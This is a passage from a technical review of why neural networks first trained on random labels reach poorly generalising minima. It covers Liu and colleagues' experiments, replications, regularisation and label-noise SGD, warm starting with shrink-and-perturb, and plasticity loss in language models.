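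With plain SGD, ResNet18 reached 84.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from random weights and 56.0% from weights first trained on random labels. Training accuracy was 100% in both cases. Results varied by less than one percentage point between seeds, so chance cannot explain the 29-point gap.

A network that has just fitted random labels classifies about one image in ten correctly, in both the training and test sets. Training on the true labels then raises accuracy by 90 percentage points on the training images and 46 on the test images. The second phase therefore learns something general about the classes, and the minimum it reaches generalises less poorly than those of Mehta and colleagues, whose networks' test accuracy fell almost to chance.

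The largest drop in test accuracy, up to 40%, occurred on CIFAR-100. DenseNet40 lost less than the other networks, but it fell slightly short of 100% training accuracy on some datasets, so not all of its final weights strictly interpolate the training data. The networks needed about the same number of epochs to fit the true labels from either initialisation, so someone watching only the training accuracy would see no sign of the problem.

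On CIFAR-10 with $N=10$, the test accuracy that plain SGD finally reached fell as the number of copies per image, $R$, increased, quickly at first and then more slowly. The time needed to prepare the start grows in proportion to $R$, so Liu and colleagues did not try very large values, and the 56.0% is therefore not a lower limit.

They also tested how easily small changes to an image cause mistakes. The Fast Gradient Sign attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In ResNet50, these shifts caused more mistakes when training started from weights fitted to random labels than when it started from random weights, as one would expect if the decision boundary passes close to many images. All these results are for plain SGD. Adding momentum, weight decay or data augmentation removes much or nearly all of the gap in accuracy between the two starting points.

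### How far the weights move

To compare distances in weight space, Liu and colleagues divide the length of the move from weights $W_1$ to weights $W_2$ by the size of $W_2$:

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1-W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of all the weights. The table gives mean distances over five runs on CIFAR-10. The good solution is the one plain SGD reaches on the true labels from a random start, and the poor solution is the one it reaches from the random-label start.

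| Network | Random start to good solution | Random start to random-label start | Random start to poor solution | Random-label start to poor solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | 0.810 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.347 |
| ResNet18 | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.207 |
| ResNet50 | 0.894 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.194 |
| VGG16 | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.953 | 0.264 |

For ResNet18, the good solution is 0.95 from the random start and the poor one is 0.88 from it. Fitting the random labels accounts for most of the move to the poor solution. The second phase corrects the output for about nine in ten training images but moves the weights only 0.21.

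The poor solution is thus about as far from the random start as the good one, so distance does not explain why plain SGD does not reach it from that start. ResNet18 is slightly unusual because its poor solution is the nearer of the two by this measure. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, the poor solution is farther in ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, though never by more than 0.14.

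In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution nearest to its start. The ResNet18 figures seem to show SGD reaching a good solution when a poor one was nearer, but they do not establish this, because the two distances were divided by different quantities. In absolute terms, the poor solution is nearer only if its weights are less than about 8% larger than those of the good one. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet50's poor solutions have larger norms than its good ones, and the same may be true of ResNet18.

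Liu and colleagues conclude that poor solutions lie close to almost every random start. The table is weak evidence for this, because the measure is not very informative when the weights grow a lot. If training makes the norm of the weights ten times as large, the distance from the start must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, whatever direction the weights have taken. A small value such as 0.21 is more informative, because it implies that the random-label start and the poor solution differ by at most 21% in norm and point in similar directions.

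DenseNet40 moved farthest in the second phase, between 0.35 and 0.54 on the four datasets, and also lost the least accuracy. This fits the idea that a solution is poor because it retains much of the random-label start, but a comparison of four architectures can only suggest it.

Under plain SGD on the true labels, the random start and the random-label start lie in different basins of attraction. The random-label start has high loss because the network there confidently gives the wrong answer for most training images. From there, plain SGD descends to a poor minimum nearby.

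### An earlier version, repetitions and doubts

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *Classical generalization bounds are surprisingly tight for Deep Networks*, had already trained networks on wrong labels before correct ones. They randomly exchanged the labels of a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a five-layer convolutional network on them for 30 epochs, and continued for 80 epochs with the correct labels. From each run they picked the saved weights whose training loss was closest to 0.006, to compare networks with nearly equal training loss.

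Test error rose with the share of wrong labels in the first phase, but stayed between 31% and 41%. Accuracy therefore fell by at most ten points, compared with 29 for ResNet18 in the later experiment. Liao and colleagues used a smaller network and no altered copies of the images, and 30 epochs may not have been long enough for the network to fit all the wrong labels. Test error rose similarly when they skipped the first phase and started from larger random weights.

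Liao and colleagues explain how networks with the same training loss can differ so much on new images. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing each layer's weights by their norm leaves every classification unchanged and divides the output by $\rho$, the product of the norms. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the loss on one example is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,\rho\,\tilde f(x)}\big),$$

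where $\tilde f$ is the output of the network with normalised weights. If $\rho=50$ and $y\tilde f(x)=0.1$, the loss is 0.0067. If $\rho=100$ and $y\tilde f(x)=0.05$, the loss is the same, although the normalised network now gives the correct class only half the lead. Large weights can therefore conceal small margins.

The networks that had begun with more wrong labels did have larger products of norms. After Liao and colleagues normalised the weights, test loss was almost exactly a linear function of training loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, however, all the normalised losses lie within 0.004 of 2.303, the loss of a network that gives each of the ten classes the same probability. In this range, the loss measures little more than the correct class's average lead over the others. The linear relation shows that a network with a smaller average lead on its training images also has a smaller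 one on new images, but it does not explain why training on wrong labels makes the lead smaller.

A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' 2020 NeurIPS submission objected that Liao and colleagues had already used the same sequence of training phases. The reviewer also pointed to work by Poggio and colleagues, in which the spread of the initial weights determined the test accuracy of the minimum. The objection is fair about the idea, but Liu and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy, used sixteen combinations of network and dataset, and tested what removes the effect.

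Another reviewer asked whether zeroing pixels was essential, since other kinds of data may have no natural equivalent. Some alteration is necessary whenever $R$ is greater than 1, because no network can give different labels to identical images. But the published results do not show how much of the drop would remain with a single unaltered copy of each image. The same reviewer suspected that a minimum found at a low learning rate might be lost when training on the true labels restarts at a high one. That would narrow the gap between the two starts, so it cannot have caused the gap.

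Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues repeated part of the experiment for the Reproducibility Challenge 2021. They rewrote the original PyTorch code in JAX and trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds per setting. Their accuracy curves closely followed the published ones, including the gap between the two initialisations under plain SGD.

Liu and colleagues used path norms and the Frobenius norm as signs that the poor solutions are more complex. Path norms add up the products of the weights along every route from input to output, and the replicators could not reproduce these measurements. For the Frobenius norm, they found a similar trend but values around $10^5$, whereas the original plot for ResNet18 has values around $10^{50}$. The largest number in single-precision arithmetic is about $3\times10^{38}$, so the original axis must contain an error or show some other quantity. The replication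 therefore supports the accuracy result but leaves the evidence from norms in doubt.

Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues also noticed that the original code differs slightly from the paper's description. It sets only one colour channel of each chosen pixel to zero, which produces coloured specks instead of black ones. They kept this behaviour in their version, so their results do not show whether it matters.

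*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) also uses the method of Liu and colleagues, in this case to produce a poor minimum as the starting point for a different algorithm. The resulting network had zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a large language model.

### What random labels leave in the weights

Fitting random labels can also help a network learn faster later. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16 on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different CIFAR-10 images. In one setting, the network fitted the second set faster than one that started from random weights, whether the second set had true or random labels. It learned more slowly in another setting, which used a different initial scale and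 50 random classes instead of 5.

Maennel and colleagues trace the faster learning to the principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation between inputs. In small patches of a photograph, for example, overall brightness varies a lot and fine checkerboard patterns vary very little. They proved that training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal components as the data if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the initial weights have no preferred direction.

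The proof uses symmetry. Take coordinates along the principal components, so that the input coordinates $x_1,x_2,\dots$ are uncorrelated. Changing the sign of $x_1$ in every input leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. It has no effect on the relation between inputs and labels either, because random labels have no relation to the inputs. If one also changes the sign of $w_1$ in every initial weight vector, SGD produces the same training run with the sign of $w_1$ reversed throughout. After training, the weight vector $(w_1,w_2,\dots)$ is therefore as likely as $(-w_1,w_2,\dots)$, and so

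$$\mathbb E[w_1w_2]=-\mathbb E[w_1w_2]=0 .$$

The same holds for every other pair of coordinates. The weights are uncorrelated along the principal components of the data, so these directions are also principal components of the weights.

The argument fails with true labels, because changing the sign of an input coordinate may change which label is correct. Maennel and colleagues nevertheless measured almost the same agreement between weights and data in convolutional networks trained on true labels. They suggest this is because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the label of the whole image.

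The proof does not determine how large the weights become along each component. In experiments, the spread of the weights was greater for components with a greater spread in the data, up to a point, and then decreased for the components with the largest spread. To test whether this pattern causes the faster learning, Maennel and colleagues drew new first-layer filters at random with the same variances and correlations. In a small convolutional network, these filters gave nearly the same speed-up as training on random labels.

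They then computed starting weights for all three convolutional layers of another small network directly from its training images. After 100 steps of training on true labels, the network had 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%. Because the advantage shrank from nine points to three, the results are stronger evidence that the computed weights speed up early training than that they lead to a better final solution.

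The slower learning in the other setting comes from the later layers. A ReLU unit's incoming weights receive no gradient while the unit outputs zero. Maennel and colleagues counted how many test images activated each unit. Immediately after the switch to the new images, many units in the later layers stopped responding to almost all of them, and some never recovered. Fitting the random labels had specialised these units to particular training images, so less of the network was available for the new task. In a small network, widening the layer before the output from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm.

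A more recent comparison found another difference between weights fitted to true and to random labels. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, which indicates how evenly the matrix spreads its strength over different directions. It depends on the singular values $\sigma_i$, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along perpendicular directions:

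$$\text{effective rank}=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Effective rank is higher when the singular values are closer to equal. Two equal values give 0.69, while values of 9 and 1 give 0.33. Yunis trained a fully connected network, a VGG network and an LSTM for speech recognition, a type of sequence network, with a constant learning rate. In all three, the middle layers had a higher effective rank after training on random labels than after training on true ones. A plausible reason is that images of the same class share features, so a few strong directions are enough to separate the classes, whereas random labels are unrelated to those features.

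Yunis also compared the strongest output directions of each layer with the strongest input directions of the next. Some of these directions stayed matched throughout training with true labels, but with random labels they matched only early in training. Both differences were clearest in the fully connected network. The LSTM did not fit its random labels completely, so its results do not describe interpolating solutions.

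These measurements may help explain why a short second phase leaves a network with a poor solution. When a matrix changes, the square root of the summed squared changes in its singular values is at most the Frobenius norm of the change in the matrix. For ResNet18 in the experiment of Liu and colleagues, the norm of the change in the weights was only about a fifth of the norm of all the weights, so the large singular values of the network as a whole cannot have changed much. The small ones, which also contribute to the effective rank, could have changed considerably. Yunis did not retrain the networks on true labels after fitting random ones, so it is not known whether the poor solutions have a high effective rank.

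### When a random-label phase helps

The "positive" effect that Maennel and colleagues report is mainly a gain in training speed, so it conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' findings than it appears to. In the two VGG16 settings described above, final test accuracy on true labels was lower after the random-label phase than from a random start, even where training was faster. Maennel and colleagues mention this result but do not investigate it. Liu and colleagues also found lower accuracy, though the size of the effect may differ.

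In their wider experiments, Maennel and colleagues found a few exceptions. Some VGG16 networks had higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only the first layer came from the random-label phase. On ImageNet, with 500,000 images in each phase, a complete VGG16 also gained slightly in one setting. The gains from the first layer alone fit their account, in which early layers acquire useful directions and later ones specialise. In a second series on CIFAR-10, with a wider range of settings, they saw no improvement in test accuracy.

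The two experiments also differ in what the network must change in the second phase. Liu and colleagues use the same images in both phases, so the network must replace the outputs it has just memorised. Maennel and colleagues use different images in the second phase and replace the output layer with a new random one. What the network memorised about the first images then matters less, though it can still do harm through the specialised units.

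Maennel and colleagues also shrink each layer's weights back to their initial norm before the second phase, except in ResNet18. Training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge the weights, which changes the size of each later step relative to them. Without this correction, a change in training speed might come from the size of the weights rather than anything the network had learned about the images. Liu and colleagues keep the enlarged weights, and their size may contribute to the drop in accuracy, since large starting weights affect generalisation. Neither group tests this by changing only the scale of Liu and colleagues' starting weights.

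Maennel and colleagues use momentum throughout, without weight decay or data augmentation. Momentum alone removes most of the accuracy gap in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. One would therefore expect Maennel and colleagues to find a smaller drop in accuracy even if they had kept the same images and output layer.

In the workshop paper *Learning from Setbacks*, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023) addressed the apparent contradiction. They used minimal models that isolate the effect to study the conditions under which a random-label start leads to solutions that generalise poorly. Their candidate explanations included the quality of the learned features and complex structure in the data.

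A random-label phase can also help by changing the relative size of the layers. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trained networks on tasks with an exact rule. In the parity task, for example, the input is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the correct output is the product of a few of them. Networks that first trained on a small set with random labels then learned the rule faster from a large set with correct labels. The gain was about the same whether the small set had random or true labels. A Transformer also learned addition with remainders faster after such a phase.

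Liu, Goel and colleagues analyse a simplified network with one output weight $a$ and a list of first-layer weights $w$ of length 1:

$$f(x)=\frac a2\,(w\cdot x)^2-1 .$$

The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$, which starts close to zero, so $w$ changes very slowly at first. How quickly $a$ grows depends on the average of $y\,(w\cdot x)^2$ over the training set, where $y$ is the label. When the correct output is the product of two of the $d$ input numbers and the data are unlimited, this average is typically of order $1/d$ at the start. On $N$ examples with random labels, the positive and negative terms cancel except for a chance imbalance of order $1/\sqrt N$.

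For $d=100$ and $N=400$, the two quantities are of order 0.01 and 0.05. The output weight therefore grows about five times as fast on the small set with random labels as on unlimited correct data. $a$ grows in a direction unrelated to the task, but its larger size makes the first layer learn faster afterwards. Liu, Goel and colleagues reduced the advantage of the small set, and in some cases removed it, by choosing the initial scale or the learning rate of each layer separately.

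This mechanism differs from the one that Maennel and colleagues describe, because their rescaling would undo a change in the layers' norms. It also operates under much more favourable conditions than those of Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas. In the analysis of the simplified network, the first phase ends as soon as $a$ is large enough, long before the network would have to memorise the random labels. The second phase uses unlimited correct data, so a solution that fits only a fixed training set is no longer a minimum of the loss.

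## What lets training leave a bad starting point

Several common additions to plain SGD greatly reduce the harm done by a random-label start. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with all eight combinations of data augmentation (random crops and flips), weight decay (0.0005) and momentum (0.9). They used the same learning-rate schedule each time, and every network fitted nearly all the training images.

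| Additions to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, random-label start | Gap in points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
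| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues write that each addition alone lets SGD largely escape the bad start but not reach the accuracy of a random start, and that with any two together the accuracy no longer depends on the start. Some of their figures do not fit this. Momentum alone leaves a gap of 0.2 points between the two starts, about as large as the variation between runs. Combining augmentation with weight decay or with momentum leaves a larger gap.

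Weight decay alone gave much less consistent results. Accuracy varied by 3.7 points around the mean from the random-label start, but by less than 0.1 from a random start, so some runs from the random-label start probably recovered much further than others.

When training already uses momentum, data augmentation raises accuracy by about four points from either start, and weight decay alone adds nothing. Augmentation therefore improves final accuracy even when the bad start no longer lowers it.

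### Penalties or larger steps

Liu and colleagues think explicit regularisation lets SGD escape a bad starting point because it penalises complicated models even when they fit the data poorly. This changes the loss far from any minimum and makes good solutions easier for SGD to find.

This explanation does not cover momentum, which adds no penalty to the loss. With momentum of strength $\beta$, training follows

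$$v_{t+1}=\beta v_t+\nabla L(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,v_{t+1}.$$

If the gradient stays at $g$ for many steps, $v$ approaches $g/(1-\beta)$, which is $10g$ for $\beta=0.9$. A learning rate of 0.1 with momentum then moves the weights about as far per step as a learning rate of 1 without it. Liu and colleagues did not run plain SGD at a learning rate of 1, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of momentum from that of larger steps.

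A reviewer of Liu and colleagues' submission had similarly objected that a large learning rate might distort the weights enough for the network to forget what it had memorised, and that a smaller rate could then let it converge. The reviewer also pointed out that the runs with all three additions spent many epochs at imperfect training accuracy before the learning rate dropped, while plain SGD fitted the data quickly. This long plateau might have helped the network to leave the bad region. The reviewer could not work out how the strengths of momentum and weight decay had been chosen. Liu and colleagues said that they had tuned for fast convergence, yet plain SGD converged faster than SGD with these additions.

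Liu and colleagues accept that plain SGD might escape a bad starting point with an extremely large learning rate for a few steps. They used a standard decaying schedule to separate the effect of regularisation from that of the learning rate. But the same nominal rate gives a different effective step size with momentum than without it.

Later work on grokking also suggests that larger steps can end a long period of poor generalisation. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a small Transformer was trained on modular arithmetic at an effective learning rate too low to generalise. Raising the rate and then lowering it again brought the model to perfect test accuracy quickly, even after several hundred thousand steps at the low rate. The task has an exact rule, so the result may not carry over to training on photographs.

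Weight decay can also increase the effective step size. ResNet18 normally contains batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread over the minibatch. Halving the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output unchanged but doubles their gradient, so the next step is four times as large relative to the weights.

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) calls weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer". The paper finds that in image networks weight decay helps by strengthening the implicit regularisation that SGD already provides. Liu and colleagues also believe that regularisation changes the course of training, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the benefit comes from the penalty itself or from the change in SGD's behaviour.

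*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) found that weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) that normally occurs during training. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations that occur once sharpness reaches the limit for stable training.

### How far regularised training moves

Liu and colleagues also argue that regularised training escapes because it moves much farther from the random-label start. They divide the distance moved by the norm of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the result is 12.4 with all three additions and 0.21 with plain SGD. With the additions, it ranges from 7.2 to 83.0 across their networks and datasets.

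Such large values mean that the weights shrank a great deal. If the final weights have norm 1, the ResNet18 weights moved a distance of 12.4, so their starting norm was between 11.4 and 13.4. Dividing every starting weight by 13.4 would give the same distance, although the weights would still point in the same direction.

Dividing the distance by the norm of the starting weights avoids this problem. The result is between 0.93 and 1.09 with the three additions, and between 0.17 and 0.26 under plain SGD. By this measure, regularised training moves about four to six times as far as plain SGD, whereas the published figures suggest sixty times.

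Weight decay is strong enough at these settings to cause the shrinkage. At a learning rate of 0.1, it multiplies the weights by 0.99995 each step. If nothing else acted on them, the full schedule of 350 epochs would reduce them to about 4% of their initial size. Momentum makes the shrinking about ten times as fast, which would leave almost nothing. In a linear model, weight decay removes the part of the initial weights that fitting the training data leaves unchanged, and something similar may happen in ResNet18.

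Liu and colleagues report distances only for plain SGD and for SGD with all three additions together, so these distances do not show how momentum works without weight decay. Momentum alone, with no weight decay to shrink the weights, nearly closed the gap in accuracy, so shrinkage cannot be the only way to leave a bad starting point.

### Noise at an interpolating solution

Once a network fits every example exactly, the randomness of minibatches no longer moves its weights. For the squared loss, the gradient on example $i$ is

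$$\big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta).$$

At an interpolating solution, the factor in brackets is zero for every example. The gradient of every minibatch is therefore zero, so plain SGD stays there even if the solution generalises poorly.

Damian, Ma and Lee, in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied SGD with fresh noise added to the labels at every step. If each label $y_i$ becomes $y_i+\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is randomly $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, the gradient at an interpolating solution is $-\epsilon_i\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$. This is zero on average but not in any single step, so the weights keep jittering.

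The jitter gradually pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 c(v)u^2$, a valley with its floor at $u=0$ and walls whose steepness $c(v)$ varies along the valley. Without noise, gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the floor. If noise keeps $u$ jittering with a mean square of $s^2$, the average gradient for $v$ is $\tfrac12c'(v)s^2$, so $v$ drifts towards places where the walls are less steep.

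For general models, Damian, Ma and Lee proved that SGD with label noise behaves approximately like gradient descent on $L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)$, where

$$R(\theta)=-\frac{1}{2\eta}\operatorname{tr}\log\!\left(I-\frac\eta2\nabla^2L(\theta)\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a minibatch. The Hessian $\nabla^2L$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. A direction with curvature $h$ contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\log(1-\tfrac{\eta h}{2})$ to the penalty $R$. When $\eta h$ is small in every direction, each contribution is close to $h/4$, so $R$ is about a quarter of the sum of the curvatures. The contribution grows much faster as $h$ approaches $2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, curvatures of 1, 10 and 19 contribute about 0.26, 3.5 and 15.

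The proof assumes that the model is smooth and that training starts close to an interpolating solution. It shows that SGD comes close to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is nearly zero, but this point may not be the flattest solution. The proof also does not show that flatter solutions generalise better, although Damian, Ma and Lee argue informally for a connection.

They tested the method on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. One run started from a network with 48% test accuracy, produced with the random-label method. SGD with label noise brought it to within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary minibatch SGD reached from a random start. Another run started from a solution with 76% test accuracy, found by full-batch gradient descent, and matched ordinary SGD. In both runs, test accuracy rose as the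 sum of the curvatures fell.

Label noise may not fully explain these results. Damian, Ma and Lee trained the 48% network at a learning rate of 0.01 and then varied the maximum rate in the runs with label noise. Higher rates had a stronger effect. Their theory predicts this because $\lambda$ is proportional to $\eta$, but a higher rate can also drive training away from a sharp minimum without label noise.

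If a weight is a small distance $w$ from a minimum, along a direction with curvature $h$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves it to $(1-\eta h)w$. When $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance, so the weight moves away. The largest stable curvature is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 20 at a rate of 0.1, so a poor minimum can be stable at the lower rate and unstable at the higher one.

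SGD has a stricter stability limit than full-batch gradient descent because its minibatches are random. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that an interpolating solution can be linearly stable for SGD only if its curvatures sum to at most $2/\eta$, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. If the solution has thirty directions of curvature 1, full-batch gradient descent is stable because each curvature is below 20, but SGD is unstable because the curvatures sum to 30.

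The survey *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that shows a difference between full-batch gradient descent and SGD. The experiment trained a network on small pictures of clothing with full-batch gradient descent until it had almost converged, then switched to SGD. The weights left the nearby minimum and settled at a different one with slightly lower test error.

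Instability is a less likely explanation for the effect of momentum. In the theory of Damian, Ma and Lee, momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty on curvature ten times as strong, but it also raises the highest stable curvature from $2/\eta$ to $3.8/\eta$, so it permits sharper minima than plain SGD does at the same learning rate. If momentum undoes the effect of a random-label start through larger steps, this is probably because the network moves farther and with more noise before it fits the data.

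Liu and colleagues did not add label noise in the second phase, but a network first trained on random labels fits the true labels badly, so minibatch noise is large at first. The noise fades as the network learns the true labels. Data augmentation probably prolongs it, because a network that fits the original photographs can still get some new crops wrong. Label-noise theory does not fully describe ordinary minibatch noise. Damian, Ma and Lee constructed a small model in which minibatch SGD moves around a circle forever, so SGD cannot be minimising any fixed penalty there.

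### Warm starts

A starting point can be bad even if the network has seen only correct labels. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they converged, then continued training on all of it, a method known as a warm start. The warm-started networks fitted the full training set but were less accurate on held-out images than networks trained on the full set from random weights, even though both halves of the data came from the same source.

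| Network and training method | Dataset | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet18, SGD | SVHN | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Fully connected network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 39.6% |

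A warm start did little harm to logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss has no poor local minima. But for ResNet18, a few epochs of initial training on half the data were enough to lower the final accuracy.

These experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate in Liu and colleagues' work. Ash and Adams then tried rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with four batch sizes, in every combination across the two phases. Some warm-started ResNets did as well as randomly initialised ones but took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. This supports the reviewer's objection, because SGD without data augmentation could leave this milder bad start under suitable settings.

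Weight decay did not close the gap. With strengths between 0.0001 and 0.01, the warm-started ResNets remained four to five points behind. This need not contradict Liu and colleagues, because the shrinkage in each step depends on the learning rate multiplied by the strength. At these strengths, the shrinkage was at most a fifth of that in Liu and colleagues' runs at their initial learning rate. At a strength of 0.1, it was twice theirs and the average gap was still nearly nine points, although accuracy varied widely between runs.

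Ash and Adams did find a simple remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before training on the larger dataset, they shrink every weight and add a little random noise:

$$\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta+p,\qquad p\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

In one experiment, a ResNet received the CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 and was trained to convergence after each new batch. With $\lambda=0.6$, it was as accurate as a network trained from scratch each time and trained much faster. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave even higher accuracy.

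Their explanation is that a warm-started network already fits the old examples, so these produce small gradients, while new examples produce large ones. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms or batch normalisation, multiplying the weights by $\lambda=0.6$ reduces the outputs to about 8% of their previous size. The predicted class for each image stays the same, but with much less confidence, so the old examples again produce sizeable gradients.

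Shrinking only the last layer also lowers the network's confidence, but it did not solve the problem. Adding noise without shrinking helped only partly. In one comparison, warm-started networks reached 50.8% accuracy in 14 minutes without noise. Adding a lot of noise raised this to 54.4% but took 165 minutes, while networks starting from random weights reached 55.2% in 34 minutes.

In the ReLU networks described above, the shrinking step alone keeps every classification the network has learned. This suggests that the classifications learned in the first phase do not prevent a warm-started network from generalising. Large weights may contribute to the poor generalisation, since networks that start with them often learn less useful features. A random-label start is a harder case because its classifications are also mostly wrong.

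Later refinements include DASH and L2 Init. *FIRE* (2026) describes DASH as shrinking weights by different amounts depending on how well their direction matches that of the loss gradient. L2 Init adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2$, which pulls the weights towards their random initial values $W_0$, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. L2 Init is based on the assumption that the initial values are the best place to learn from.

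Ash and Adams also tested pretraining, in which the first phase uses a different dataset. Pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small, but with more data a random start was frequently better. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of these two starts.

### Loss of plasticity

Warm starting is closely related to loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes between losing the ability to fit new data and losing the ability to generalise from it. Poor minima are an example of the second, since the network still fits its data perfectly. Most experiments on plasticity change the task abruptly, but the loss of plasticity was smaller when the task changed gradually.

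*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) uses warm starts to study the two abilities separately. The networks first train on 10% to 100% of the training set with some wrong labels, then on the full set with correct ones. This setup combines Ash and Adams's partial data with a weaker form of the wrong labels that Liu and colleagues used.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for loss of plasticity in GPT-style language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among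 the eight languages, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

At first, training on other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that a model with $P$ weights begins to lose plasticity after

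$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations far beyond the largest model in the experiment, and some of the smaller models do not fit the curve well.

The three smallest models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested on a constant mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes between languages were not the only cause. The researchers did not find a single explanation. The weights tended to grow, and in some models more units became nearly inactive, but neither change consistently matched the decline in learning. Weight decay at the common strength of 0.1 did not prevent the problem.

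This experiment measures how fast a model learns and does not compare interpolating solutions. It shows that earlier training can still be a handicap in language models, but not that these models reach poor minima like those Liu and colleagues reported.

Long pretraining can also make a language model worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but scored over 2% lower on several standard tests after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. They found no such decline in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

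The OLMo-1B versions came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so the rate might have contributed to the difference. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in each run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement in the model before noise or fine-tuning.

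This kind of sensitivity needs a different remedy from a random-label start. Larger steps may help a network forget wrong labels, but they can also destroy useful knowledge in a pretrained language model. Springer and colleagues found that restricting changes to the model reduces this damage but can limit how well it learns the new task.

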